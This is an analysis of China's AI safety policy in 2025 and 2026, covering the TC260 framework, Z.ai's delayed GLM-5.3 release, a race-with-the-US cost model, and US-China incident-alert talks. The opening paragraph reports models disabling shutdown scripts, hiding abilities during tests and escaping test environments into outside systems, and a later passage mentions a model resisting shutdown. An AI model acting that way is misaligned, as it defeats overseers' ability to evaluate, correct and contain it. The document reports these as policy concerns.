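TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version of its guidance on AI risks, on 14 September. The framework is much more specific about loss of control than a government that cared only about censorship would need. It describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of test environments and entered real outside systems. The committee also warns that AI may be starting to speed up its own improvement, at a pace and in a direction that people might not foresee or control. It wants AI to stay under human control at all times and calls for research on shared rules for catastrophic risks.

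The same list of dangers includes illegal AI output and foreign countries cutting off China's supply of chips. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) complains that foreigners who welcome China's interest in AI safety may overlook how differently the state understands the term, and the list supports this. The warnings about loss of control can still be sincere, because a party that demands a monopoly on power has an obvious reason to fear machines that ignore orders.

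The framework is non-binding guidance. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Its predecessor, which TC260 released in September 2025, introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Grading could later support binding rules that are stricter for more dangerous models.

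Not all official bodies treat loss of control as urgent. The think tank that tested the coding models accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. If top leaders agree, their limited spending fits both the original theory and the argument about horizons, because leaders won't spend much to prevent a danger they doubt, as with reports of famine.

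### Money, staff and private restraint

China launched its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats its creation as important evidence of how Chinese thinking on AI safety is changing. But the association is a research network, according to its Chinese name, and not a regulator that can halt a release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had brought together evaluations of more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025.

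Nobody has published a reliable figure for China's spending on preventing AI catastrophes. Research is growing. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on the safety of the most advanced models in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) adds that most of the research groups are at universities and that broad donation figures don't show how much money reaches independent researchers. The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort, because a paper can require anything from one student's time to a large computing budget.

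In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a department to keep its models within human intentions and safety limits. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that it would be the first of its kind at a leading Chinese AI laboratory. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (2026) says it will initially recruit ten researchers. Even at a generous 5 million yuan each, they would cost 50 million yuan a year. China's reactor improvements after Fukushima cost an estimated 1,600 times as much.

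A company's safety policy can commit it to tests or delays that the law doesn't require. By December 2025, 12 companies worldwide had published policies on the risks of their most advanced models, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The paper also cites Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development is so expensive that companies are tempted to comply only superficially.

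The clearest Chinese example of costly restraint is the developer Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3, a model announced in August 2026 that was nearly as good at hacking as American models. Z.ai delayed the release of the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run and alter it, and restricted the most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

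The delay gave software maintainers time to work through the 2,436 vulnerabilities that Z.ai had listed in 269 open-source projects. But it could reduce the danger only temporarily. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once its weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). TC260 also warns in its framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy.

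Testing by Concordia AI suggests that this attention to hacking has gone further than work on loss of control. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Coalition composition predicts this difference, because state firms and security agencies want protection from hackers now. Performance legitimacy predicts it too, because the public would notice a successful cyberattack but not a model that might one day resist shutdown.

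### Growth and the race with the United States

The leadership has set much more precise goals for using AI than for limiting it. The cabinet's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Cities compete to attract developers with subsidies and vouchers for computing power, according to Lawfare. Under TC260's framework, AI innovation and development are the first priority, and regulators should give new products room for mistakes. New AI companies are easy to count, so cadre evaluation also encourages officials to promote AI.

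Chinese models are close enough to the frontier that restraint would seem to give up a lot. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a day it took first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's most advanced available model. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) contrasts this with a speech Xi gave the next day, in which he encouraged open-source AI but also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

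Beijing has strategic reasons to let companies publish their models' weights. Open models help China work around limits on its access to chips and spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries, as Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains. Companies that lack the chips to serve every customer also benefit, because they can still win attention and investors by giving their models away, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*.

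Nonetheless, Reuters reported in July that the government was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes this as a sign of growing concern about the models' hacking abilities. China had new AI export controls by late October, though Concordia AI judged that they did not mean the end of open-weight models. Export controls are weak evidence of concern for global safety, because a government would also use them to keep a valuable technology from its rivals.

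Rivalry can stop a government from buying protection that it values. Suppose the measure that is worth 50 billion yuan a year to China costs 20 billion, and that slowing down alone would cost China another 60 billion by letting the United States pull ahead. China adopts the measure alone only if

value of the lower risk > direct cost + cost of falling behind,

and 50 billion is less than 80 billion. If the United States took an equally effective measure at the same time, the risk would fall twice as far and neither country would fall behind. China would gain 100 billion for 20 billion.

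But China would gain even more by cheating. It would keep the 50 billion of protection from American restraint and gain a lead worth 60 billion, for a total of 110 billion, compared with a net gain of 80 billion from keeping its promise. So each country would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise. This invented example leaves out the size of China's winning coalition, and an American president would face a similar choice.

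### China's AI diplomacy

China has called for international cooperation on AI safety for several years. Its 2025 action plan on global AI governance contained detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that it was unclear how anyone would carry them out. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated purpose is to help developing countries catch up in AI. Such help may win China friends and customers, but it does little by itself to prevent catastrophe.

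Talks with the United States concern risk more directly. The two governments met once, in Geneva in May 2024, then held no direct talks on AI safety for two years. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

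US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed at the September meetings a system for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that a few days later, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold another round in November. The White House announced that the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

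An alert channel is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Chinese officials concealed SARS and the Wuhan outbreak from their own superiors, so a company that has lost control of a model may not tell Beijing in time for Beijing to tell Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) argues that the talks will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

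Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi gives up little by making this promise, since few leaders want a machine to be able to start a war without their approval.

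### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists think China's leaders have begun to take catastrophic risks seriously and might accept limits if the United States did too. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, point out that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have recently spoken in public about very advanced AI and stressed safety testing. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments discuss how fast to develop the most powerful models. TC260's warnings and the delay of GLM-5.3 also support this view.

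Sceptics expect Beijing to use AI talks with America for other purposes. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suspect that it wants a chance to complain about export controls, and recall that diplomats, not technical experts, led its delegation in Geneva. A former American official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* remembers that Beijing agreed to discuss AI partly because it saw little downside.

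The September talks are modest evidence against the suspicion about export controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip restrictions out of the discussion of the alert system. Beijing still accepted a channel within days. But the channel requires little of Beijing, so a government that cared only about appearances could have accepted it too. The optimists have good evidence that Chinese officials and developers are thinking about catastrophe, but much less that the state will pay to prevent one, because the delay of GLM-5.3 was a company's decision and lasted only until the weights became public.

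Commentators also disagree about what to ask of China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the talks to exchanging technical practices and exclude export controls and open models. This would avoid the problem of cheating, since sharing a better test for dangerous abilities needn't slow either country down. It would also not address the forms of restraint that require the most sacrifice.

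McGuire would instead combine narrow talks with "maximum pressure on export controls". Pressure could work if Washington offered to relax the controls in return for verifiable restraint. Without such an offer, pressure could make Beijing more afraid of falling behind and less willing to slow down. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and the dispute over them remained unresolved afterwards.
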